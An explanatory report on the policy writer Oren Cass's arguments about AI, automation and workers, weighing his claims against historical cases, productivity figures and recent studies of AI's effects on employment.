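# Oren Cass on AI, Workers and the Labor Market

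## Who Oren Cass is and how he thinks about work

Oren Cass is an American conservative policy writer and the founder and chief economist of American Compass, a think tank that favors tariffs, tighter immigration and more power for workers over their pay and conditions. He argues that trade, immigration, finance and labor policy, not technology alone, determine how workers fare, and that this is as true of artificial intelligence (AI) as it was of the steam engine. He doubts that AI will soon put large numbers of people out of work, and he wants governments to support paid work before they hand out cash.

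Cass worked as a management consultant at Bain & Company from 2005 to 2015, according to the Sun Valley Writers' Conference's profile *Oren Cass*. While there, he also earned a law degree from Harvard and directed domestic policy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. He then spent four years at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, and founded American Compass in 2020. He traces his doubts about Republican economics to the Romney campaign. In a podcast interview that Bateman and Cass (2026) published as *Oren Cass*, he recalls giving Romney the standard party briefing on trade. Romney said that was fine but asked what they were going to do about China. Cass looked for an answer and came to think that economists had given the question very little serious thought.

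His ideas now carry weight in Washington. Introducing him on the New York radio station WNYC, in *A 'New Conservative' Take*, host Brian Lehrer called American Compass central to the populist economics behind some of Donald Trump's agenda, but added that Cass also criticizes part of what Trump has done. In *The Many Contradictions of a Conservative Labor Movement* (2025), a writer in the socialist magazine Jacobin charged that American Compass offers narrow help to selected workers and leaves management in control of the workplace.

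### What an economy is for

Cass likes to begin by asking what markets are for. He says economists usually answer that they are for consumption, so the ideal economy gives people the most consumption for the least work. When Bateman, the father of a one-year-old, joked that this sounded ideal, Cass replied that by the same logic Bateman should have stayed single and had no children. Cass values consumption, but once people have met their basic needs, he thinks it matters at least as much that they have a vocation that lets them contribute and support a family, and that they can stay near relatives and friends in the place where they grew up.

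He worked this out at length in *The Once and Future Worker* (2018). Its "working hypothesis" is that long-term prosperity depends above all on a labor market in which workers can support strong families and communities, so public policy should put that labor market first. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, Cass writes that work has value because of "what it means to the person performing it", what it allows that person to provide for a family, and the standing it gives them in their community. On this view, a job is worth more than a government check of the same size, and an AI boom that raised everyone's consumption but left many people without work would be a failure even if the state compensated every one of them.

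The book's proposals cover five areas. On the demand for labor, Cass holds that slow growth in output has hurt workers more than automation has. On supply, he would send fewer young people to college and more into vocational training. He wants tighter limits on trade and immigration, and he links China's arrival in the world economy to the loss of two million American jobs over 12 years. (The economist Michael Strain, whom the Claremont reviewer cites, thinks such losses are tiny compared with the number of jobs Americans leave and start anyway.) He prefers cooperatives or works councils, in which employees and managers deal with each other inside the firm, to today's combative unions. He also proposes a wage subsidy, a public payment added to a low-paid worker's wage for each hour worked. J.D. Vance, Marco Rubio and Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to Barack Obama, praised the book,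 according to The Politic's *An Interview with Oren Cass, Author of The Once and Future Worker*.

The most serious objection goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote that consumption is the sole end of production. In *Eager to Protect the Past, Oren Cass Would Harm Every Worker* (2019), a RealClearMarkets contributor accused Cass of reversing Smith's principle so that people live to work, and of wanting to protect the jobs of the past. Bateman raised a more concrete version with Cass, suggesting that this might simply be a very good time in America's economic history, since houses are bigger than they used to be, medicine keeps people alive longer, and far more people go to college and live to enjoy a retirement.

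Cass told Bateman that material living standards are higher than ever and that redistribution has spread the gains across the income scale. But he thinks those figures leave out whether a person can find a stable job with dignity and whether their town is thriving or declining. Cass also distrusts the price statistics. If houses became twice as big and cost twice as much, economists would record no inflation, since the buyer gets twice the house. But a family that finds only big houses on the market still has to pay double, and can no longer afford what it once could. American Compass compiles a "cost of thriving" index on that principle.

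The housing point is fair, but it is a complaint about a shortage of small houses, which builders could fix without anyone changing their mind about work. The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim about dignity and place, which is a judgment about what makes a life go well. Consumption figures cannot refute that judgment, nor can they support it for a reader who would happily swap a dull job for a check for the same amount.

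The Claremont reviewer has a more practical worry, that Cass overrates policymakers' ability to fine-tune a complicated labor market and plays down the benefits of growth. The criticism about growth is hard to reconcile with Cass's writing on automation, where he wants productivity growth most of all.

### Robots and widgets: the 2018 article

In December 2018, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cass published an article in the Los Angeles Times titled *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it’s to help you*. He wrote that technology had not caused workers' troubles and would not cause them in the future. He argued that economists and policymakers had presided over decades of decline in the labor market and were now "delighted to have a scapegoat".

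He makes the case with an imaginary factory in which ten people each produce one widget a day. When their productivity, meaning output per hour of work, doubles, five people can make what once took ten. Cass asks whether the improvement "destroyed" five jobs before he says what caused it. The owners may have installed a robot, switched to a material that is easier to handle, or trained their staff. The arithmetic is the same each time, and nobody accuses training of destroying jobs. *The Terminator Myth*, another article from his Manhattan Institute years, uses a similar example in which an employer educates 100 workers so well that 50 could do the work.

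The factory also illustrates four other terms that the debate about AI depends on. Displacement happens when workers lose their jobs because a technology does what they did, as when the owner still sells ten widgets a day but replaces five of the workers with a robot. Augmentation happens when a technology lets workers do more or better work without replacing them, as when the owner keeps all ten workers and sells twenty widgets a day. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, are used by most of the economy, whereas a widget robot is useful only to widget makers. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and workers, and it takes time. One widget maker buys the robot this year, its rivals follow over the next ten years, and a few never do.

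If productivity doubles, the factory can keep all ten workers only if it sells twice as many widgets, because the number of jobs equals output divided by output per worker. This is why Cass blames weak output for the plight of workers, and free-market critics attack him on this point. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls "stable employment" and "strong productivity growth" contradictory aims for manufacturing, because people spend relatively more on services as they grow richer. The two aims conflict only if demand for manufactured goods grows more slowly than productivity, which the Cato writer believes is the case in rich countries.

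The comparison with training also has a limit. Training makes a worker more capable, and the employer still needs the worker, but a machine that took over every part of a job would leave no one to make more productive. Cass replies that such machines are rare. He wrote that forecasters who expect a large share of jobs to vanish treat each job as a single task, when most jobs combine many tasks and a machine can take over only some of them. He thought perhaps 5% to 10% of jobs looked fully automatable in the coming decades, and cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that automation could reach roughly half of existing tasks by 2055. Both figures are based on the technology that people could foresee in 2018.

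His main evidence came from the productivity statistics. If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per worker should be climbing quickly, and it was not:

| Period | Average yearly productivity growth | Workers needed after ten years at that rate to match the output of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | 2.1% | about 8 |
| 2000–2015 | 1.8% | a little over 8 |
| 2010–2015 | 0.7% | a little over 9 |

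For the economy as a whole, this is good evidence that no wave of automation was under way in the 2010s. But a national average can hide large job losses in particular occupations. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, made this point in *What AI Might Mean For Workers*, an American Compass discussion that Cass moderated. The internet displaced many travel agents, for example. Their number in the United States fell by 70% between 2000 and 2020, Sigelman said, before partly recovering.

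Cass acknowledged that automation could in theory raise productivity so fast that workers became redundant before new roles appeared, which would be "cause for concern", but he thought this had never happened. He also expected employers to adopt new technology only as fast as they could make it work with the employees they had, since they constantly complain that workers lack the skills for it. This reasoning is more reassuring about machines that need trained operators than about software that can carry out a task from a plain-language request.

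He blamed three kinds of policy. Schools concentrate on producing college graduates, although most Americans do not earn even a two-year degree. (In 2026 he told Bateman that roughly one young person in five goes from high school through college to a job that needs the degree.) Environmental rules have made it too costly and risky to build physical things. Lax trade and immigration policies have encouraged businesses to seek cheap labor abroad, or bring it in, instead of making their existing workers more productive.

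Cass also stresses in his book that trade and automation affect the workplace differently. A factory that automates is still there, and may even hire more people nearby. When a worker loses his job to trade, "the facility in which he once worked is likely gone", a line Samuel Hammond quoted in a review excerpted at Econlib.

### His commentary on AI since 2023

Cass had settled his view of automation before generative AI arrived, and at first he added little to it. He has no substantial known commentary on AI from 2023 and not much from 2024. He writes monthly columns for the New York Times and the Financial Times, but his known commentary on AI is mostly in his newsletter, in American Compass's essays and on its podcast, where he is usually the interviewer.

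- By July 2024: he talks with Dean W. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, about AI and American manufacturing on the American Compass podcast.
- Late 2024: he doubts that AI will broadly replace human judgment, in American Compass' *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*.
- Around January 2025: he declares himself "deeply underwhelmed", in American Compass' *Is It Interesting to Say That AI Isn’t That Interesting?*.
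- 2025: he asks Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official under Joe Biden, whether "winning" an AI race with China is a sensible goal, in American Compass' *What the AI Debate Gets Wrong with Colin Kahl*.
- September 24, 2025: he publishes his main essay on technology and workers, *Two Cheers for Automation*, in the American Compass collection *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), which also contains the discussion with Sigelman.
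- Autumn 2025: he debates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would end humanity, in American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*.
- February 6, 2026: he tells Bateman that the effects of AI on workers will depend on policy.
- Early 2026: he moderates a conversation between Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, and Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, at a Labor + AI Summit that American Compass co-hosted.
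- April 17, 2026: he interviews Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, in American Compass' *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter* (2026).
- Mid-2026: he leads a podcast panel on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, the latest known item.

Cass made most of his early argument in the two newsletter pieces. In late 2024 someone had sent him a tariff plan written by an AI model, and he thought it imitated technical rigor but showed no understanding of how governments and publics behave. This is weak evidence, since it is one anecdote about a model that has since been overtaken. The "underwhelmed" piece is more careful than its tone suggests. Cass admitted that AI was outside his expertise, invited corrections, and granted that OpenAI's o3, then new, was nearing the best humans on some math and coding tasks. He expected AI to follow the pace of earlier general-purpose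 technologies, which took years to move from laboratory to workplace and decades to have their full effect. In his account, each of those technologies took over as the gains from the previous one ran out, so AI would maintain the old rate of progress and prevent a period of stagnation. Abigail Ball replied with "Here's Why Oren Is Wrong About AI", which the podcast's page for the Kahl episode recommends alongside his own article.

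By February 2026 he sounded less dismissive. He told Bateman that AI would have dramatic effects throughout the economy, and that the outlook was much better for the typical blue-collar worker than for the high-end knowledge worker. He still expected AI to spread slowly.

His conversation with Painter two months later bore on the assumption behind that forecast. They discussed METR's "time horizon", which rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They also discussed what happens when AI systems contribute more to their own development, in which case AI may not follow the same timetable as electricity.

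## Economic reasoning and history: why he says policy decides who gains

Cass set out his theory most fully in *Two Cheers for Automation*, his September 2025 essay for American Compass. He starts from the premise that technology raises productivity. Every other effect on workers, good or bad, follows from that increase, and he thinks the economic, social and political setting determines which ones occur. He therefore calls productivity growth necessary but not sufficient for better jobs. Workers who block new machines give up any chance of a gain. But he thinks resistance starts to look rational where employers can keep the whole gain, which is why he supports automation only with reservations.

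### A factory with a new tool

His example is an imaginary "Worker Augmentation Module", a tool that halves the time it takes to make a widget. A factory that needed two full shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day would then need one. As in his 2018 article, the tool could be a machine or a training exercise. He adds that people would expect a robotic arm to eliminate half the jobs, but staff training to double the factory's output.

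If each shift employed 50 people, the arithmetic would be the same either way:

| Widgets sold per day | Widgets per worker | Workers needed | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, before the tool | 100 | 100 | – |
| 10,000, with the tool | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 15,000, with the tool | 200 | 75 | 25 |
| 20,000, with the tool | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Cass then asks who keeps the savings. If each worker costs $200 a day, the labor in a widget used to cost $2 and now costs $1. If the tool costs 40 cents per widget, the remaining 60 cents can go to buyers as a lower price, to workers as higher wages or to owners as profit. Cass also asks who builds the tool, since American workers might earn good wages making it, or the factory might import it from China.

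Cass says less about whether anyone will buy the extra widgets. If a widget sells for $5 and the owners pass on all 60 cents to customers, the price falls by 12%. That cut has to double sales to save every job, and it leaves no money for raises. A single factory might do this by taking customers from its rivals, but then the rivals cut jobs. A whole industry can do it only if people want far more of its product, as they did with cars a century ago but do not with table salt.

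Cass answers that higher wages give workers more to spend, which raises demand and so output. This argument works better for an economy than for a factory, because people who no longer make widgets can make something else. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024), a report for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, compares the economy to a hotel with rooms and staff for 50 parties. If only 45 parties come, some of the staff have nothing to do until more customers arrive. Governments and central banks can raise demand in the economy through public spending, tax cuts and lower interest rates. In the five American recessions before COVID-19, growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in what the economy could produce slowed by only 0.4. Those recessions came from a lack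 of spending, not from a burst of new technology. This is good evidence that productivity growth need not cause mass unemployment, though a laid-off widget maker may still have to move or accept lower pay.

### What the historical cases can prove

Cass's first case is early industrial Britain, where factories became far more productive while working people became shorter on average and died younger. He draws on *The Technology Trap*, by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey. The new machines required less physical strength, so mill owners hired children, who came to make up half of textile workers. Many were pauper apprentices who worked without wages, far from their families. In Cass's account, owners turned to steam and larger machines, and created good jobs for adults, only after the government introduced labor regulations.

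Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put more weight on how the work itself changed. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, note that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century. The mills could pay little because running the machines took only nimble fingers and a tolerance for discomfort, and plenty of poor people had both. They argue that wages recovered when railways, offices and more technical factories created new kinds of skilled work. In both accounts, the early gains did not reach workers. But the law and the work changed over the same decades, so one country's history is not enough to tell which mattered more.

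Henry Ford doubled wages to $5 a day in 1914, partly, Cass says, so that his workers could afford the cars they built. But a carmaker can't sell many more cars by paying its own workers more, because they are a small fraction of its customers. Higher pay has that effect only if employers across the economy raise it, and Cass finds that this happened in the mid-20th century, when unions were at their strongest. Manufacturing productivity grew fast, but output grew even faster, so both wages and employment rose.

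That period had other advantages. In the 2025 American Compass discussion, Sigelman pointed out that in 1946 the United States had the only intact industrial economy in the world. Acemoglu and colleagues add that new technology kept creating skilled factory and office jobs until about 1980, and after that mostly professional, technical and managerial ones, which often require far more education. Bivens and Zipperer point to a more recent boom, in the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity growth jumped and unemployment fell low enough to give most workers healthy raises. That boom supports Cass's view that workers gain from technology when labor is scarce, but it fits poorly with his view of trade, because he told Bateman that policy choices made in the 1990s were already putting cracks in the economy's foundation.

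The last case is the period since 2000, when wages stagnated and factory employment collapsed. Cass blames stalled output. Americans kept buying more goods, but imports met the demand, so domestic investment slowed and manufacturing productivity growth turned negative over the past decade. Germany, Sweden, Japan and South Korea all use robots at far higher rates than the United States, and China now installs half of the world's industrial robots, so robots evidently do not have to destroy an industrial base. But Cass told Bateman that Germany, Japan and South Korea run huge trade surpluses, so their factories partly supply customers in other countries, and not every country can do that at once.

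His productivity figure also comes too late to settle the question, since most of the factory jobs that disappeared after 2000 were gone by 2010. Economists who study automation do think it played a role. Acemoglu and colleagues link it to a fall in labor's share of value added in American manufacturing, the part that goes to workers as pay, from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. But that share doesn't measure jobs, and it doesn't show how many were lost to robots and how many to imports. Bivens and Zipperer point out that about 12% to 13% of employment shifted from one occupation to another in each decade from 1940 to 1980, compared with about 6% per decade since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of automation.

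These cases rule out any law that new machines always enrich workers or always impoverish them. Cass told Bateman that he did not think anyone could find such an "inherent rule". The cases are much weaker evidence that good policy will be enough with AI. In every case employers still needed large numbers of people, which gave strikes and labor laws much of their force. If AI could do most jobs without people, workers would have much less to bargain with. Cass concedes in the essay that technology might be a genuine threat to workers if AI pushed economic growth to 10% a year, which he does not expect.

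### What he would change

Most of Cass's remedies aim to increase worker power, meaning workers' ability to win better pay and conditions through scarce labor, legal standards or organization.

- Trade barriers make it relatively cheaper to produce at home, so firms that want American customers have more reason to employ Americans. Cass told Bateman that his goal is balanced trade, in which countries buy roughly as much as they sell, and that tariffs also give Washington leverage in negotiations.
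- Immigration limits deny employers a supply of cheap labor, so they have to raise pay, train people or buy machines. Farms have gone the other way, expanding their use of seasonal visa workers from fewer than 50,000 in 2005 to more than 300,000 in 2023.
- Curbs on financialization, the practice of running firms as assets for extracting cash, would push managers to use higher productivity to expand and not to cut staff. Cass proposes no specific rule in the essay.
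- Employer-based training would pay firms directly to take on inexperienced workers and put them on a career path, so that the training comes with a job.
- Industrial policy would put public money into developing and installing new technology.
- Labor standards would outlaw business models that depend on easily exploited workers and leave firms to compete on productivity.
- Worker organizations would bargain over pay and over how employers introduce new tools. Cass expects technology companies to design different products once the people who use them have a say.

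The trade and immigration measures work by making labor scarce. Cass defends scarcity in a Financial Times column, writing that a company unable to hire thousands of experienced biochemists at the minimum wage has a bad plan, not a biochemist shortage. But creating scarcity this way can work against his other aims. Tariffs on machinery make automation more expensive, and a firm with less foreign competition may find it easier to raise prices than to modernize. If firms do respond to a labor shortage by automating, their workforce grows only if output grows faster than productivity, as in the widget example.

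Cass thinks investors have come to reward job cuts for their own sake. His examples are Wells Fargo, which celebrated 20 straight quarters of falling employment, and Verizon, whose chief executive described the company's success on headcount by saying "it's going down all the time". He contrasts this with Adam Smith's assumption that owners would naturally prefer to employ their own countrymen. But Smith made that remark in a chapter arguing against import restrictions, which makes him an unusual source to cite in support of tariffs.

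Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has also criticized executives who brag about layoffs. Fortune (2026) quoted him in June saying that anyone who boasts of firing two-thirds of a workforce thanks to AI "might as well just go sign up for the Bernie Sanders manifesto". By then, technology companies had laid off roughly 117,000 people that year, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Karp seemed worried about a political backlash, whereas Cass thinks the cuts themselves are bad for the economy. Karp also has a product to sell. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says U.S. labor workers won’t lose their jobs* (Mathews, 2025) reported that he had already dismissed fears that AI would replace skilled laborers.

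In March 2026, Cass brought together Karp, who sells AI, and O'Brien of the Teamsters, a union leader who accepts new technology on conditions. In the 2025 discussion, Cass had summarized O'Brien's view that employers should listen to workers' concerns and guarantee them part of the gains in return for their support. The Teamsters began by managing teams of horses, and their logo is still a horse.

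Cass's essay uses trucking as an example. Once trucks drive themselves, he suggests, a long-haul driver could spend part of the day supervising a fleet from a control center and part of it unloading deliveries, earn far more, and be home for dinner. This would be a better job, but Cass does not say how many such jobs there would be. If one person can supervise ten trucks, the other nine drivers would need either enough unloading work or jobs elsewhere.

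### Whether the technology itself matters

Bivens and Zipperer agree with Cass that worker power matters more than machines, and also use trucking to make the point. Trucking companies first installed electronic "black boxes" to check that drivers were resting as the law required. Employers now use them to avoid paying for time when the truck is not moving. The same device could prove how long a driver had waited, unpaid, to pick up a load at a port. Bivens and Zipperer suspect that the stronger Teamsters union of the 1950s would have kept the boxes out.

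Bivens and Zipperer favor easier union organizing, stronger social insurance and sustained low unemployment, which are more conventional remedies than Cass's. They think globalization has significantly widened wage inequality but cannot explain most of the increase, so they would expect less from tariffs than Cass does. They also see little use for labor policies aimed specifically at AI, a position that the Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated in a May webinar. The agreement on worker power between a conservative and two left-leaning economists is striking, but all three assume that AI will behave like earlier technologies, and Bivens and Zipperer admit that it might not.

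Acemoglu and colleagues challenge the idea that AI is neutral. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new line of work with almost no workers to displace. All three could raise productivity, but only the third is clearly good for workers, because it creates demand for skills that few people have.

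In the widget example, Cass describes his tool only by how much time it saves, which is a weakness because a robot that makes a skill worthless looks the same as a lesson that improves it. Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too much technology that makes skills worthless, because leading firms expect to earn more from automating expertise and AI researchers treat machines that surpass people as their highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest policies including changes to the tax code, more competition and more say for workers.

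Cass accepts part of this when he predicts that developers would build different tools if workers had more power. The remaining disagreement is whether that power would be enough or whether governments must also steer research and investment.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants companies to adopt new technology quickly, rejects steering altogether. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (August 2026) argues that much of the rise in living standards comes from doing old tasks with fewer people, and that many of the jobs at risk are dull or painful anyway. About 66% of workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again when the government surveyed them, and most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These figures show that displacement usually doesn't end a working life,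 but they cover job losses of every kind, and about a third of those workers were not employed. ITIF also exaggerates the position of the MIT economists, who write that automation is neither immoral nor inherently undesirable.

AI may be difficult to steer in practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told Cass in the American Compass discussion that AI firms have only a little choice over where their systems go, because the systems are general and each user adapts them to different tasks. Clark also said that AI had spread as far in two years as the internet had in five. He suggested watching how much revenue a company earns for each dollar it spends on AI. He said the economy will stay fairly normal if the figure is $5 and many people are involved, but not if it is $100 and almost no one is.

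Sigelman thought the choice lay more with employers, who decide what to use AI for. Chris Griswold, American Compass's policy director, agreed that the outcome was not inevitable and asked whether firms would use AI to produce more or to please Wall Street by cutting staff. But Sigelman expected AI to displace far more workers than the internet had, because it is better at imitating what people do. He expected manual workers to remain scarce as the population ages and immigration stays limited, while a growing number of graduates compete for professional work that AI is automating.

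In February 2026, Cass told Bateman that he expected blue-collar workers to fare better with AI than high-end knowledge workers. He gave no reason for this forecast, but said the outcome would depend on policy toward globalization, immigration and labor, and on insisting that anyone who wants a big profit in America must earn it "employing Americans".

Cass's forecast that blue-collar workers will do better fits badly with his own theory. In the essay, he says computers made lawyers, financiers and programmers more productive and therefore more valuable, while workers in less digital industries fell behind, though he calls it an open question whether AI will change that. If AI now raises the productivity of knowledge workers most, then by the same reasoning they should gain again. His forecast makes sense only if AI replaces knowledge workers, whereas computers augmented them, and in that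 case the kind of technology matters a good deal.

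## Data and experiments: whether AI is displacing workers

Cass believes policy decides who gains from AI, but trade barriers, labor laws and unions take years to change a labor market. His argument is therefore reassuring only if AI has its effects slowly. In his 2025 essay for American Compass, he wrote that the AI revolution had so far delivered "froth without impact", and that assuming AI had no effect on anything came closest to an accurate prediction.

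### Four reasons to expect gradual change

Cass thinks people overrate new inventions because they take the old ones for granted. He cites the economic historian Robert Gordon, who showed that American output per person has never grown faster than 2.5% a year for an extended period, despite electricity, cars and personal computers. Cass adds that the early inventions captured the easiest gains, and that later ones cost more and bring smaller benefits.

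That history is a weaker guide if AI speeds up invention itself. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), contrasted inventions like the lightbulb, which raise productivity until everyone has them, with inventions that change how quickly people find new ideas. AI may already be speeding up invention in its own industry. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The rest of the economy may respond much more slowly. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti built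 a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in the model accelerates over the next 75 years, but they call the acceleration "remarkably slow".

Cass also argues that firms are slow to put new technology to use. Fifty years after Thomas Edison first lit a bulb from a generator, fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity. The Yale Budget Lab, quoted in CFO Dive, found no discernible disruption to the labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's release and noted that computers took decades to change workplaces. But AI, unlike electricity, doesn't require a new power line to every farm, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of American workers use it.

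Firms have moved more slowly than their employees. In *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) reported that about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from 5% a year and a half earlier. In North Texas, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months rose from under 19% in November 2025 to nearly 29% at the end of June 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Human Connection Still Anchors Jobs as AI Uncertainty Swirls*. AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but a firm can adopt a tool long before it reorganizes its work around it.

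The best evidence for Cass supports his argument that a job bundles many tasks, only some of which a machine can do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 through the software that tracks their engineers' work. It compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms brought in AI agents, which can complete long pieces of work semi-autonomously, their engineers produced 30% more lines of code. But the number of finished pieces of software rose too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The extra code piled up in review, where colleagues took longer to check work and sent back a larger share of it.

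Total employment at those firms hardly changed, and Chen and Stratton can rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and they can't rule out a fall of as much as 13.8%. The bottleneck will also protect jobs only while people have to do the checking.

Finally, Cass expects new work to appear as old tasks disappear, and gives the example of a truck driver who becomes a fleet supervisor. The historical evidence for this is good. Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) write in *Rebalancing AI* that new tasks have been vital to employment and wages for two centuries, and that early carmaking created jobs in oil, steel and chemicals as well as in car plants. There is much less evidence about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find flat or rising employment in occupations where people use AI mainly to complement their own work, especially among experienced workers.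 But these occupations already existed, so the finding is better evidence that AI augments workers than that it creates new kinds of work.

### What the growth arithmetic hides

Cass uses compound growth to put predictions about AI in proportion. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year, output per worker doubles in 47 years. At 1.8% it doubles in 39 years, and after 40 years the faster-growing economy is more than 10% richer. He then imagines that AI "destroys" half of all jobs over 25 years, meaning that half of today's workers could produce all of today's output. He calls this an extraordinary and unprecedented disruption, yet it requires productivity growth of only 2.8% a year.

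| Yearly productivity growth | Years for output per worker to double | Workers needed after 25 years to match the output of 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 | 69 |
| 1.8% | 39 | 64 |
| 2.1% | 33 | 59 |
| 2.8% | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 |

According to figures in Cass's 2018 article, U.S. productivity growth averaged 2.1% a year in the second half of the 20th century. At that rate, the country halved the labor needed for a given amount of output about every 33 years, and employment still grew enormously. Halving it in 25 years would be faster, but far less severe than what people usually picture when they hear "half of all jobs."

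The latest official figure for annual productivity growth is also 2.1%, for the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Cass had pointed out in 2025 that productivity was exactly where the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in early 2020, long before ChatGPT. Growth in the third quarter was stronger, at an annualized 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile. In manufacturing, the sector Cass most wants to revive, growth was only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Labor costs per unit of output fell by 0.7% across the business sector, so hourly pay and benefits rose by about 2.9%, less than output per hour. One quarter is weak evidence, but a long run of such quarters would mean that employers were keeping part of the gain.

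As the case of the travel agents showed, job losses can be severe for particular people without moving these averages much. Suppose that 2 workers in every 100 share an occupation, and that AI takes over all of their work within five years. The other 98 now produce what 100 did, so output per worker rises by about 2% over the five years, or 0.4% a year. Cass quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects AI to add a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual growth, as evidence that the effect will be "hardly transformative". But in an economy with about 160 million workers, a gain of that size could come from eliminating an occupation of more than three million people in five years. Job losses can also be concentrated in a few places. Acemoğlu and Johnson link the rapid adoption of robots in parts of the Midwest to mass layoffs and prolonged regional decline, which national productivity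 figures would not show.

### Unemployment and the failed forecasts

For direct evidence, Cass cited Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used the government's monthly household survey and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could plausibly do. Genetic counselors and financial examiners were among the most exposed, and dancers and construction helpers were among the least. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations either. Eckhardt and Goldschlag got similar results with four other measures of exposure, although two measures that relied on AI models to score the tasks showed a small relative rise in unemployment, of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

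By 2026 the difference between the two groups had almost vanished. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reran the analysis and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. It concluded that the whole labor market was softening and that AI's effect was probably small. That is a fair reading, but the comparison no longer gives Cass's view much support, because exposed workers are better educated and better paid, and such people usually fare better in a weak labor market than construction helpers do.

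Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had already reached a different conclusion, finding "a striking correlation" between the prevalence of AI and increases in unemployment since 2022 (CFO Brew, 2025). The correlation appeared whether they measured how much AI could theoretically be used or how much workers actually used it. None of these studies can separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened to office workers after the pandemic.

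Cass also took pleasure in how badly people have predicted which jobs machines will take. Derr and Wynne (2025) wrote in *Will AI replace your job?*, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, that AI would perhaps not replace people's jobs in the next decade. By Cass's account, they found that forecasts from ten years earlier correlated with neither current forecasts nor what happened. The best-known older forecast, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, put 47% of American jobs at high risk. Broady, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, notes that it rated routine, low-wage jobs as the most vulnerable and highly paid thinking jobs as the safest. Chatbots have nearly reversed that ranking.

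This is a good reason to distrust alarming forecasts and also reassuring ones, including Cass's own view that blue-collar workers will do better than knowledge workers. It also weakens his unemployment evidence, because Eckhardt and Goldschlag's groups depend on a prediction about which jobs AI can do. If such predictions are worthless, we learn very little from comparing exposed and unexposed workers.

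### Young workers and software jobs

The strongest evidence against "no effect" is the Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Cass mentioned its first version, from August 2025, and described it as a finding about programmers. The update runs to June 2026 and uses the payroll company ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. That leaves employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

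The pattern persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so it is not limited to programmers. It is strongest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and it comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Strictly speaking, this is not displacement, because most of those affected were never hired in the first place.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. Brookings cites separate research on job postings in which the decline in exposed occupations started in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against high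 rates, a popular alternative explanation.

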